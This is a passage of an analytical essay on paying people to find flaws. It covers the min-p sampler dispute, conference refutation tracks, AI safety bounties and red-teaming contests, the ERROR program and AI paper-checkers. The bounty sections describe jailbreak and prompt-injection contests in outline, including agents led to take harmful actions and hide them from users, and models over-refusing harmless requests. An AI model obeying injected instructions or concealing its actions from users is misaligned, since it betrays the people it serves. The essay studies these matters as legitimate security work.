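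Both papers challenged a widely held belief, and neither depended on readers caring about one particular study. Both also gave researchers something they could use. Agarwal and colleagues provided better statistics, and the paper on emergence offered a simple explanation that others could test on their own models. The award-winning attacks on defenses had done much the same by drawing a general lesson from many failures.

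We can't tell from two winners how many similar papers reviewers rejected. But Schaeffer won an award for one refutation and has been unable to get another into a conference, so the critic's identity can't explain the difference.

### The min-p dispute

The refutation that Schaeffer couldn't publish concerned how language models choose words. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which can make the text more varied but also turn it into nonsense. A popular sampler called top-p limits this by keeping only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%.

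Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a sampler called min-p. It keeps a token v only if

P(v) ≥ p_base × p_max,

where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and p_base is a setting such as 0.1. Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. The threshold is then 8%, so min-p keeps only the first, while top-p at 90% keeps three. If the model is less certain, the threshold falls and min-p keeps more tokens. Nguyen and colleagues reported that this improved both the quality and the diversity of the text. Their paper had the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, which selected it for an oral.

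A doctoral student at Stanford spent three months trying to improve on the min-p sampler. He began to suspect that he could make almost any sampler look best by choosing which results to present, and Schaeffer offered to help him investigate. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) published the resulting critique, also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*.

The critics began with a study in which people had rated stories for quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues had left the ratings for plain sampling, without min-p or top-p, out of their paper, although these made up a third of all the scores. The critics compared min-p with top-p and plain sampling on both ratings at three temperatures, making 12 comparisons. Min-p was significantly better in five at the 5% level, but in only one after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests to reduce the risk of counting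 a chance result.

The original claim that min-p was consistently better "across all settings" needed stronger evidence than this. But the same figures don't show that min-p is no better. It had the highest average in all 12 comparisons, and if there were no real differences, one would expect fewer than one significant result in 12. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because the same people rated every sampler and so the tests aren't independent. The critics' conclusion that min-p didn't outperform the others rests partly on a null result, and failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

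Their other main experiment, which was much larger, tested four samplers on grade-school mathematics problems, using nine models in two versions each. Together with a second round of tests, it took about 6,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A sampler's best score tends to rise with the number of settings tried, so the critics tried the same number for each sampler. The best scores were then about equal for most models. When the critics repeated the tests with a different prompt format, at the authors' suggestion, min-p scored higher than the other samplers on two models.

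The paper had also claimed that more than 54,000 projects on GitHub used min-p. The figure came from searching GitHub for the method's name, which returned many false matches. Three of the four ICLR reviewers and the area chair had praised this popularity. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the number before the final version, but ICLR did not reconsider the oral.

Nguyen and colleagues revised the paper in response, adding the missing ratings and thanking Schaeffer and Kazdan for "constructive discussions". They had originally reported the lower of two scores for top-p and the higher of two for min-p in a comparison judged by another language model. The revised paper gives the higher score for both. They also ran a second study with human raters, which they say reinforced their findings, and they cite independent tests that support those findings. The critics say that min-p did better in the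 second study only in conditions where it scored lower than it did elsewhere.

The revised paper still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity. Nguyen and colleagues defend comparing samplers at the same temperature because people often choose a temperature and keep it. Their own results for one model, Mistral 7B, show why the two sides disagree. The table gives the percentage of grade-school mathematics problems the model solved.

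| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 |

Min-p holds up much better as the temperature rises. But someone who wants correct answers would choose the lowest of these temperatures, where the two samplers are about equal. So min-p seems to deserve its reputation for robustness at high temperatures, but the critics are right that this doesn't make it a better sampler in general.

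Schaeffer reports in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* (2026) that conferences have repeatedly rejected the critique. One reviewer called it unprofessional and urged the critics to contact the original authors, whom they had already met twice. Another objected to targeting one paper or group. The critics therefore extended the critique to a second sampler paper, an ICLR 2026 oral, and proposed general standards for such comparisons. An ICML 2026 reviewer then said the standards were "largely well known" and gave the work 1 out of 4 for originality. ICML also referred the work for an ethics review, and the ethics reviewer advised removing its "targeted/accusatory framing".

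The reviewers had some reason to object to the tone. The title accuses the original authors of exaggeration, and Schaeffer's later post calls the GitHub figures "fabricated", although a careless search explains them. But reviewers can ask for a milder title without rejecting the analysis, and several of the errors were serious enough for the original authors to correct.

According to Schaeffer, the uncorrected claim also affected later work. A paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025 found that language models give strikingly similar answers to the same question. The researchers used min-p to try to increase variety, but 81% of pairs of answers were still very similar. They concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer objects that this test is weak evidence about samplers that do increase diversity. His objection applies only to the conclusion about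 training, since the finding that models answer alike doesn't depend on min-p.

### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues got credit for proposing that large conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, but not for the min-p critique they offered as a sample submission. NeurIPS accepted the proposal for its position-paper track in 2025 and discussed it in a panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*.

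The new track would use ordinary peer review with different criteria. Reviewers would check that a critique is rigorous, concerns a central claim, and helps future research, and would consider how influential the criticized paper is. The original authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the paper it criticizes. Review might not be anonymous, because critics may need to cite their public exchanges with the authors.

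The proposal avoids the word "reproducibility" because the track would cover more than failed replications. The track would follow the example of the Datasets and Benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created in 2021 after deciding that researchers had too little incentive to publish such work. The paper on similar answers won its award in that track, so work in a separate track can still earn prestige.

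One objection to the new track is that important refutations already get into the main conferences, as the awards in 2021 and 2023 show. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that critics still find it harder to get their papers accepted. This is plausible, especially for a critic who has found a serious error in one paper but has no broader lesson to offer. But the track might not help with most such errors, because it would favor critiques of influential papers.

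Others may worry that the track would attract petty complaints or feuds between research groups. Its proposers would rely on strict criteria and a right of reply to prevent this. They also acknowledge that refutations can be wrong, citing the first attack on Fort's defense, which exceeded its own limit on pixel changes. Involving the original authors should help catch such mistakes, but it could also let them obstruct a valid critique, so editors would need the power to overrule them.

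A refutations track would do little for researchers whose own ideas don't work. Karl and colleagues suggest special tracks and workshops for null results, and a few exist, including the long-running NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better". Workshop papers usually count for much less than conference papers when researchers apply for jobs.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

NeurIPS is instead trying a track for reproducibility studies, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which became an official track in 2026. Joelle Pineau started the challenge at ICLR 2018 as an exercise in which people picked a published paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. Some university courses built their teaching around it. The organizers gradually added rewards, moving publication to TMLR in 2023 and holding a conference at Princeton in 2025.

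A study must first pass TMLR's normal review. A committee then checks that it suits the track and decides whether to offer a poster or a talk at the conference in Sydney in December. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, studies may examine work published at leading conferences and journals since 2025. The organizers welcome both failed and successful replications, and studies that test whether a result holds in new settings.

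The papers remain TMLR publications. Their authors get a chance to present them to the NeurIPS audience, but the papers do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. This is still considerably better than just posting a failed replication online, and careful work can be accepted without a new method.

NeurIPS planned to send authors its decisions on October 7, but there doesn't seem to be a public count of how many papers the new track accepted. The 88 papers announced in NeurIPS (2026), 64 of them from TMLR, belong to a separate Journal Track, and a paper can't appear in both. Without a count or any record of how hiring committees treat the new track's papers, it is too early to say how much credit the track provides.

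The min-p critique would fit the track's subject, since the paper it critiques appeared at ICLR 2025. Several reviewers had told Schaeffer to submit it to the reproducibility challenge or a workshop. He objected that ICLR had given the original paper an oral presentation, while the correction would get "a poster in a side room". A place at NeurIPS partly answers that complaint, but ICLR would still not have to tell readers of the original paper about the critique.

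## Bounties and red-teaming prizes for flaws in AI systems

Critics who get little credit from conferences might still get paid. A few people have offered bounties for errors in published papers, but AI companies mostly use bounties to find flaws in their own products.

A bounty has five parts: a target, a qualifying flaw, a judge, a price and a disclosure rule. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the target was GPT-5.5, only in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. The qualifying flaw was a universal jailbreak, defined as one prompt that would get the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biological safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI was the judge. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find such a prompt, and could choose to pay smaller amounts for partial successes. Participants had to keep all prompts, answers, findings and communications secret.

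A bounty usually pays only people who find a qualifying flaw. In paid red teaming, a company hires people to attack its system and pays for their time whether or not they succeed. In a prize contest, the organizers divide a fixed sum among the best entrants at a deadline, so somebody usually wins even if all the flaws are minor. Many programs combine these, for example by holding a contest that pays extra to the first person who makes a particular model fail in a particular way.

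### The arithmetic of a bounty

A searcher who cares only about money should take part if

p · R > c,

where p is the chance of winning, R is the reward and c is the cost of searching. Suppose a search takes 40 hours and the searcher values an hour at $50, so that c is $2,000. A reward of $25,000 is then worth pursuing if the chance of winning is above 8%.

That chance depends on how many other people are searching. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, an economic model of bounties, assumes that each searcher finds an existing bug with probability q and that the reward goes to one of the finders at random. With n independent searchers, each can expect to earn

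R · (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n.

If q is 10% and the reward is $25,000, the expected reward is $2,500 for a lone searcher, $2,048 each for five and $1,952 each for six. The search costs $2,000, so a sixth person would stay out. But there is a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance that all five miss the flaw. To attract 20 searchers, the company would have to offer about $46,000, and there would still be a 12% chance that they all missed it. These figures assume that everyone is sure the flaw exists. If they thought it only 50% likely, the rewards would have to be twice as large.

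*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach and Mamageishvili, 2023) models a search by people who differ in their ability to find something. In the model, even an unlimited crowd may fail to find it, and inviting more people can lower the chance of success. A single prize gives the best chance of a find, but may not be the best choice for an organizer who also cares about the cost.

Further flaws tend to be harder to find than the first. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of software bounties, models this by multiplying the chance of a find by a constant factor below 1 after each success. If the factor is 0.8, the chance after ten finds is about 11% of its starting value. The reward would have to be roughly nine times larger to make searching equally attractive.

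### What an unclaimed bounty shows

Companies also use bounties as evidence of safety. If n independent searchers would each find an existing flaw with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its AI system has a flaw, and 20 people search independently, each with a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. If they all find nothing, the company should lower its estimate to about 11%. But if the 20 searchers fall into four groups whose members think so much alike that they all find a flaw or all miss it, the company effectively has only four searchers. They would miss an existing flaw 66% of the time, so the estimate should fall only to about 40%.

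People who search for flaws with similar AI tools may well find the same ones. Perhaps a third of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once, according to Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. Anthropic also sees more rediscovery as models improve. Partly for this reason, starting in 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious bugs it finds in other people's software, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*.

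Independent searchers will often find the same easy bug, though, so duplicate reports don't prove that searchers think alike. If 20 independent searchers each have a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, about 69% of the flaws they find will be found more than once. For safety, it matters whether the searchers also miss the same flaws, which duplicate reports can't show. A company could test the search by planting a flaw of its own, which *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) suggests as a way to give people more reason to search. If nobody finds the planted flaw, their failure to find others is little evidence that none exist.

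Anthropic has several times offered bounties for breaking its safeguards. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a bounty with the same maximum reward for breaking a prototype that screened both the user's prompts and the model's answers. In two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but no one found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

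In February 2025 Anthropic put an updated version online for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. This time 339 people tried. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and the company judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. It had announced cash prizes only on the third day, so we can't tell whether the money or the extra practice led to the later successes.

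If each of the 339 participants had a 1 in 339 chance of finding that jailbreak, a group of 183 similar people would have missed it about 58% of the time. This estimate is rough because it relies on one success against a different version of the safeguard. The prototype may have been harder to beat because it also refused too many harmless questions, and the public test had an automatic grader that gave attackers quick feedback. Still, the 183 failures were weaker evidence of safety than they might seem.

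Anthropic later reported that attackers had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against a redesigned safeguard, finding one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, though the public test had lasted about 3,700 hours in total, and its one universal jailbreak came near the end.

### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, has run the largest public contests. In March and April 2025 it held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute. Entrants attacked 22 AI agents (language models that can take actions with tools) without knowing which model was which. Each of the 44 scenarios had a rule that the agent was supposed to follow, such as keeping some information confidential. An automated system judged the attacks, and the institute's staff reviewed appeals.

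Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Entrants succeeded against every model, in about 1.5% to 6.5% of attempts. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not much more robust than the others.

The prizes totaled $171,800 and went to 161 people, an average of about $1,070 each, or less than $3 per successful attack. Some of the money went to people who found harmless requests that an agent wrongly refused. This was sensible, because a developer can make an agent look very robust by training it to refuse almost everything.

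Five people tied for first place with 924 distinct successes each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. They had probably run out of new combinations of model and scenario to break. We therefore can't tell from the ranking which of them could have found the most serious or unusual flaw.

Gray Swan then ran a contest on prompt injection with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Attackers had to get an agent to take a specific harmful action and, usually, to hide it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer concealed it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

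Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Despite the low rate for Opus 4.5, attackers beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and they beat Gemini in all 37. But they had advantages that real attackers usually lack, since they could see the whole conversation and the organizers had asked companies to switch off additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound on how often such one-step attacks would work.

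Successes in this contest rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, whereas finds in the model of software bounties become rarer. Software companies fix reported bugs, but nobody fixed these models during the contest. The organizers also removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack could count again. One person's template, with minor changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 8,648 successes therefore represent far fewer separate flaws.

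Some successes were also much more informative than others. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues tried a selection of the attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. So paying the same amount for every success would be a poor design because it would encourage people to attack the weakest models, where they learn the least about the others.

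*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommends such contests as a source of adaptive attacks, which a fixed test can't provide. CAISI helped analyze the competition's results.

People who can devise such attacks may be getting harder to find. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan opened a new prompt-injection contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the startup Reflection AI. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models. In 2024 a clever entrant could usually jailbreak any company's model within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking AI agents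 takes more technical skill. As successful attacks become less likely and take more effort to find, organizers have to offer more money to keep people interested.

### Bounties at AI companies

An earlier version of OpenAI's biological bounty, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), required answers to ten questions instead of five. It offered the same $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts.

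In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty for problems outside the usual definition of a security vulnerability. It covers, for example, prompt injections that take over a user's agent and answers that reveal proprietary information about how a model reasons. A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least half the time, which makes reports easy to check but leaves out attacks that could do a lot of damage. An injection that works 10% of the time would take over about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read it. The program also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns such as the biological bounty.

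Finding ordinary software flaws can pay far more. OpenAI raised its rewards for them in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a basic reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. One person could therefore make as much from a single software flaw as 161 people shared in the 2025 contest, and nearly seven times what OpenAI offered for a universal biological jailbreak.

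OpenAI pays extra for reports that help engineers develop a fix, and a software bug is usually easier to fix permanently than a jailbreak, so the difference in rewards doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI worries less about biological weapons. But the higher rewards for software bugs give skilled searchers an obvious reason to work on those instead.

### Paying for a tendency

Most bounties pay for a single event, such as a break-in. But language models give varying answers, and their developers often admit that some will be bad. A contest in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried to deal with this. *To Err is AI* (2024), the organizers' account of the contest, argues that "vulnerability" is not always a useful concept for systems that behave probabilistically.

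The contest's target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with its model card, a document describing the model's abilities and limits. According to an entrant who wrote about the contest for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the card claimed that OLMo would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Someone who gets one toxic answer has found a vulnerability, but the card's claim could still be true. To establish a flaw, an entrant had to show that the model misbehaved more often than the card indicated.

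This takes many samples. Suppose someone asks 20 suitable questions and OLMo fails to refuse two, a refusal rate of 90%. A model with a true refusal rate of 95% would do at least this badly about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that OLMo's true rate is below 95%. If OLMo fails to refuse 20 out of 200, the refusal rate is still 90%, but a 95% model would do at least this badly only about 0.3% of the time.

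A CSET writer first earned a small bounty for a jailbreak after adding some statistics. The next day the organizers introduced a higher tier, which required a substantial flaw and hundreds of samples. The writer noticed that OLMo's model card didn't mention legal advice, so the next test was to ask OLMo to summarize laws that did not exist, and it readily made up their contents. The judges wanted 20 different prompts instead of the original eight, and the expanded entry won the grand prize for best single submission. The model card now warns that OLMo may give professional advice by accident and can't replace a qualified professional.

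The entry revealed an omission and wasn't strictly a break, because the card had made no claim about legal advice. It may still have been more useful to the card's readers than another jailbreak. Statistical flaws are harder to judge than single events, because someone who checks enough groups will eventually find one with a low score by chance. CSET's writer asks whether a refusal rate of 90% for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. Judges can guard against chance findings by testing the reported weakness on new questions before they pay.

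Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and others ran in 2022, paid for tasks that reverse this trend across whole families of models. Each entrant submitted a set of test questions, and the organizers ran them on models of many sizes. One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3.

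The organizers had offered up to $250,000, including a grand prize of $100,000, but they awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each because no entry met the stricter criteria of importance and reliability for a higher prize. The winners had found real trends in the models the organizers tested, but most of those trends did not continue when Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the eleven tasks on models trained with about five times as much computation. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, and on six it fell at first and then recovered.

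### What bounties miss

Bounties work best for flaws that someone has already thought of. A new kind of flaw may not fit any category the bounty covers. OpenAI can make exceptions in its Safety Bug Bounty, but only for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A model's tendency to flatter its users, for example, might not qualify, because the harm might be slow and have no simple fix. Organizers can let entrants choose what kind of flaw to look for, as OpenAI did in a 2025 contest on one of its open-weight models, but then the judges have to decide which discoveries matter after seeing them.

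Even a precise list leaves room for dispute. Anthropic decided that one of the four successful jailbreaks in its public test was universal, one was borderline and two were not. It paid all four participants a total of $55,000, although it had announced only $30,000 in prizes. Searchers can't count on such generosity when they decide whether to spend 40 hours on a bounty. A neutral judge would make the reward more predictable, and the UK institute partly filled that role by reviewing appeals.

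Secrecy is harder to avoid. An effective jailbreak for biological questions could help someone hurt people, and the transfer results suggest it might work on other companies' models even after one company has blocked it. After the prompt-injection contest, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its models and gave government institutes the full set. It released only 95 successful attacks to the public, none of which had worked on a closed model.

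But companies could keep the prompts secret and still publish the number of searchers, the hours they spent and the number of qualifying flaws they found. Anthropic did this in 2025, so readers can estimate how strongly its searchers' failures suggest that the model is robust. Without such figures, people outside the company can't tell whether a bounty went unclaimed because the model is robust or because hardly anyone tried to win it.

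Nondisclosure agreements also deprive searchers of academic credit. A doctoral student who spends three months on the biological bounty can't publish the finding even after winning, and gets neither money nor a paper after failing. Open contests offer slightly better career rewards. The ten leading entrants in 2025 got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, and the new contest site offers training certificates. For someone without an academic career, such as the lawyer from Melbourne, these rewards may be worth more than a publication.

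Still, the papers from these contests mainly benefit the people who run them. Dziemian and colleagues work for Gray Swan, AI companies and the two government institutes. They traced four of the five widely effective attack templates to one entrant each, but refer to these entrants only as "individual users". The Inverse Scaling Prize handled this better by inviting its winners to co-author the paper about the results, which appeared in TMLR in 2023. Contest organizers could offer co-authorship to anyone whose discovery becomes one of the main findings, without publishing any dangerous prompts.

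## Paying people to find errors in published research

Errors in published papers are harder to price than jailbreaks. A company that pays for a jailbreak can test it by running the prompt, but people can agree that a paper contains a mistake without agreeing on how much it matters. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper on national debt. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce it for a class and found that a key calculation left out 5 of the 20 countries it was meant to cover. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024), Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

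A software company gets a better product from a bug report, but researchers whose paper turns out to be wrong may lose some of their reputation, and most of the benefit goes to their readers. These researchers also often hold the data and code that a critic needs.

### The ERROR program

ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research) pays people to look for errors in published research. The psychologists Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern started it in February 2024 with Ruben Arslan, then at Leipzig. They had 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) from a fund at Bern and planned to check 100 papers over four years.

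The ERROR team picks papers that other researchers cite often, mainly in psychology, and asks the authors for permission. It then looks for a reviewer with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. The reviewer checks the code, the statistics and the references, and the authors can reply. A third researcher, called a recommender, decides how serious the errors are and what the authors should do about them. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, the advice can range from a small correction to a retraction. ERROR posts the review, the reply and the recommendation online, but only the journal can change the published paper.

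| Who | For what | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Bonus that rises with the severity of the errors | up to 2,500 |
| Authors | Answering questions and supplying data | 250 |
| Authors | Extra if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | 250 |

At these rates, checking a paper costs up to 1,500 francs if it is sound and up to 3,750 if it has the worst kind of error. The budget is 2,500 francs per planned paper, so even with no other expenses, the program could pay the top bonus for fewer than half of the papers.

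The bonus gives reviewers a reason to look hard for errors but also to exaggerate them, so someone else has to decide how severe each error is. The authors' extra 250 francs does little to offset the risk of a public correction and is closer to a thank-you for the time they spend finding old files.

Getting authors' consent has been the main obstacle. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers but had consent for only 17. Most of the other authors didn't answer. Some had lost their data or said they couldn't legally share it. Security researchers don't need permission to break a defense whose code is public, and many machine learning papers could also be checked without permission. ERROR applied to the Swiss National Science Foundation in 2024 for money to extend its work to AI research.

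Reviewers are also scarce. Those with the right skills are often doctoral students or postdocs, who may hurt their careers by criticizing someone senior. Authors worry about junior colleagues too. Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa and the first author to go through the process, offered a paper he had written alone. He explained in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he didn't want to expose a former student who had yet to find a permanent job.

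### What the reviewers found

In five of the completed reviews, three papers had only minor errors, one had moderate errors and one had a major error.

Russell Poldrack of Stanford, who reviewed Wessel's paper, found a coding mistake in a figure and some wrongly copied values. He had checked only a tenth of the studies Wessel had surveyed, so Wessel had his trainees recheck all of them. They found more mistakes and made some new ones. Wessel then estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained. The journal's editor decided that none of this warranted a correction.

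Another review covered a 2017 paper that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. According to *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, the reviewer, Florian Pargent, noticed that one of the paper's methods could make its models look better than they were. But the authors had also tested the models on a separate group of people, and their conclusions held up there.

A review can also be useful when it confirms a result. The reviewer of a 2014 paper had to repair the authors' code before it would run, and then obtained the same main results. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* notes that the authors agreed to post cleaned data and working code. A bonus based on the severity of errors pays little for this kind of work.

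The moderate errors were in a 2020 study of people's moods during the pandemic. The researchers wrote that they had corrected for running many statistical tests, but they did so only in the supplement. With the correction, 11 of the article's 42 significant results were no longer significant. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* recommends correcting the article, although its main conclusions stand.

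Eric Hehman and colleagues had made the major error in a 2018 paper on police killings in the United States. They reported that Black people made up a disproportionate share of those killed in regions where White residents scored higher on tests of implicit prejudice and stereotypes. They essentially measured this as the Black share of people killed minus the Black share of the population. Suppose Black people are 5% of the population and 10% of those killed in one region, and 20% and 40% in another. Their share of deaths is twice their share of the population in both regions, but the difference is 5 points in the first and 20 in the second. Anything that varies with the Black share of the population can therefore seem to predict the disparity.

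In a model that handled this better, the link with racial prejudice was no longer significant, but the link with a stereotype associating Black people with weapons remained. The recommender judged that the error affected a core conclusion and advised the authors to seek a correction, according to *Error report for Hehman et al. (2018)*. That seems right, though a more lenient judge could have emphasized the link that remained. Hehman discussed the verdict openly, and colleagues praised him for it in posts that ERROR shared.

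We can't estimate how common errors are from these results, although the University of Bern's *ERROR* project page lists that as one of the program's aims. If one paper in a random sample of five has a major error, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. This sample also isn't random, because authors who agree to a review are probably more careful than those who don't reply.

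### Paying critics before publication

Nicholas Coles, a psychologist, avoided some of these problems by inviting critics before he published. In 2020 he and several colleagues paid a "red team" of five researchers $200 each to go through one of his unpublished studies. They promised another $100 to charity for every critical problem the team found, and a neutral arbiter decided which problems counted.

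At that stage an author can fix a mistake without a public correction. Giving the bonus to charity also gives the critics less reason to exaggerate. But the researchers who most need a red team may be the least likely to hire one, and a single trial can't show that red teams work better than ordinary peer review.

Wessel and Poldrack considered making a search for errors part of peer review. Wessel suggested offering a postdoc $1,000, which is a little less than a week's pay at a salary of $58,000 a year. He thinks publishers could easily afford this but will never do it. Poldrack thinks large enough payments could work, but there are too many submissions to check them all.

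### Knuth's reward checks

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded people who find errors in his books for more than fifty years, with much smaller sums. The usual reward is $2.56, because, as he explains in Knuth, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, 256 pennies make "one hexadecimal dollar". (In base 16, which programmers often use, 256 is written 100.)

Most recipients kept Knuth's checks as trophies. In 2008 he reported in *Recent News* that people had cashed only 9 of the first 275 checks he had sent since the start of 2006. He stopped writing real checks that year because criminals were using the account numbers printed on them. Since then he has issued certificates from the fictional Bank of San Serriffe, which give recognition instead of money.

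People kept looking for errors. In *My Knuth reward check* (2011), the programmer Ken Shirriff describes setting out to find one while on vacation. The first error he thought he had found came from his own confusion, and the second was already on Knuth's list. The third, on page 574, earned him a certificate.

Knuth has advantages that ERROR lacks. He is the author, the judge and the person who pays, so nobody has to ask for his consent, and he can correct the next printing. His books are also famous and carefully written, so finding a new error is an achievement. The uncashed checks show that people valued the trophy at more than $2.56, but not that a large payment would have made no difference.

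### AI systems that check papers

In early 2025, AI systems still missed most errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Guijin Son and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them. Only 6% of the errors it reported were among the 91, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

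False alarms had become much less of a problem by the end of that year, at least for errors with a clear right answer. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Federico Bianchi and colleagues built a checker on GPT-5 to find mistakes in formulas, calculations, figures and tables in papers from leading AI conferences. They report that human experts confirmed 263 of 316 alleged mistakes, or 83%.

Detection improved even faster. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on economics papers that evaluate government policies. Models found about 30% of the errors in early 2025 and about 83% by February 2026, and in July one model found 99%. The 99% figure applies to papers with a single known error, and models do worse when a paper has several. The test covers only the types of error in the researchers' classification, so it can't measure how often models miss other types.

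Checking papers for errors has also become much cheaper. In March 2025 Elizabeth Gibney reported in *Nature* that the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort to check papers with AI, was spending between 15 cents and a few dollars per paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the lowest cost of catching half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

Someone still has to check what the models report. If f is the cost of finding an alleged error, j the cost of judging it, and v the share of alleged errors that are real, each confirmed error costs

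(f + j) / v.

Suppose finding an alleged error costs $1 and an expert charges $50 to judge it. If 83% of alleged errors are real, each confirmed error costs about $61, and making detection free would save only about $1. If only 6% are real, each confirmed error costs $850. So once detection is cheap, reducing false alarms and speeding up judging save far more money than making detection even cheaper.

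Knuth has run into this problem. At a lecture on December 3, he said that single emails now list more than 200 errors and that as many as 300 reports arrive in a day (Faisal, 2026, *Donald Knuth Says Claude Solved a Problem That Stumped Him for Weeks*). At five minutes each, 300 reports would take 25 hours to check. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at anything submitted after November 25 until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the relevant book. A random sample had suggested that the vast majority of recent reports were repeats. Some of the AI-assisted work is very good, though. At the lecture, he said that an agent had found a deeper error in one of his proofs and suggested a fix.

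Paying people to find errors that a model can detect from a paper, its data and its code will probably become pointless, because the reward would go to whoever ran the model first. It would make more sense to pay people to confirm errors, work out whether they change the conclusion, and get authors and journals to correct them. Paying people to find errors could still be worthwhile when the search requires additional work, such as repeating an experiment.

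Models will also do more of the judging, since they can rerun an analysis with the mistake corrected and compare the results. For now, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott consider the models' confidence scores too unreliable to show when human review is unnecessary. Even with better scores, someone would have to decide what counts as a core conclusion, as in the Hehman case, and authors may be slow to accept a model's assessment of their work.

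### Money and credit as motives

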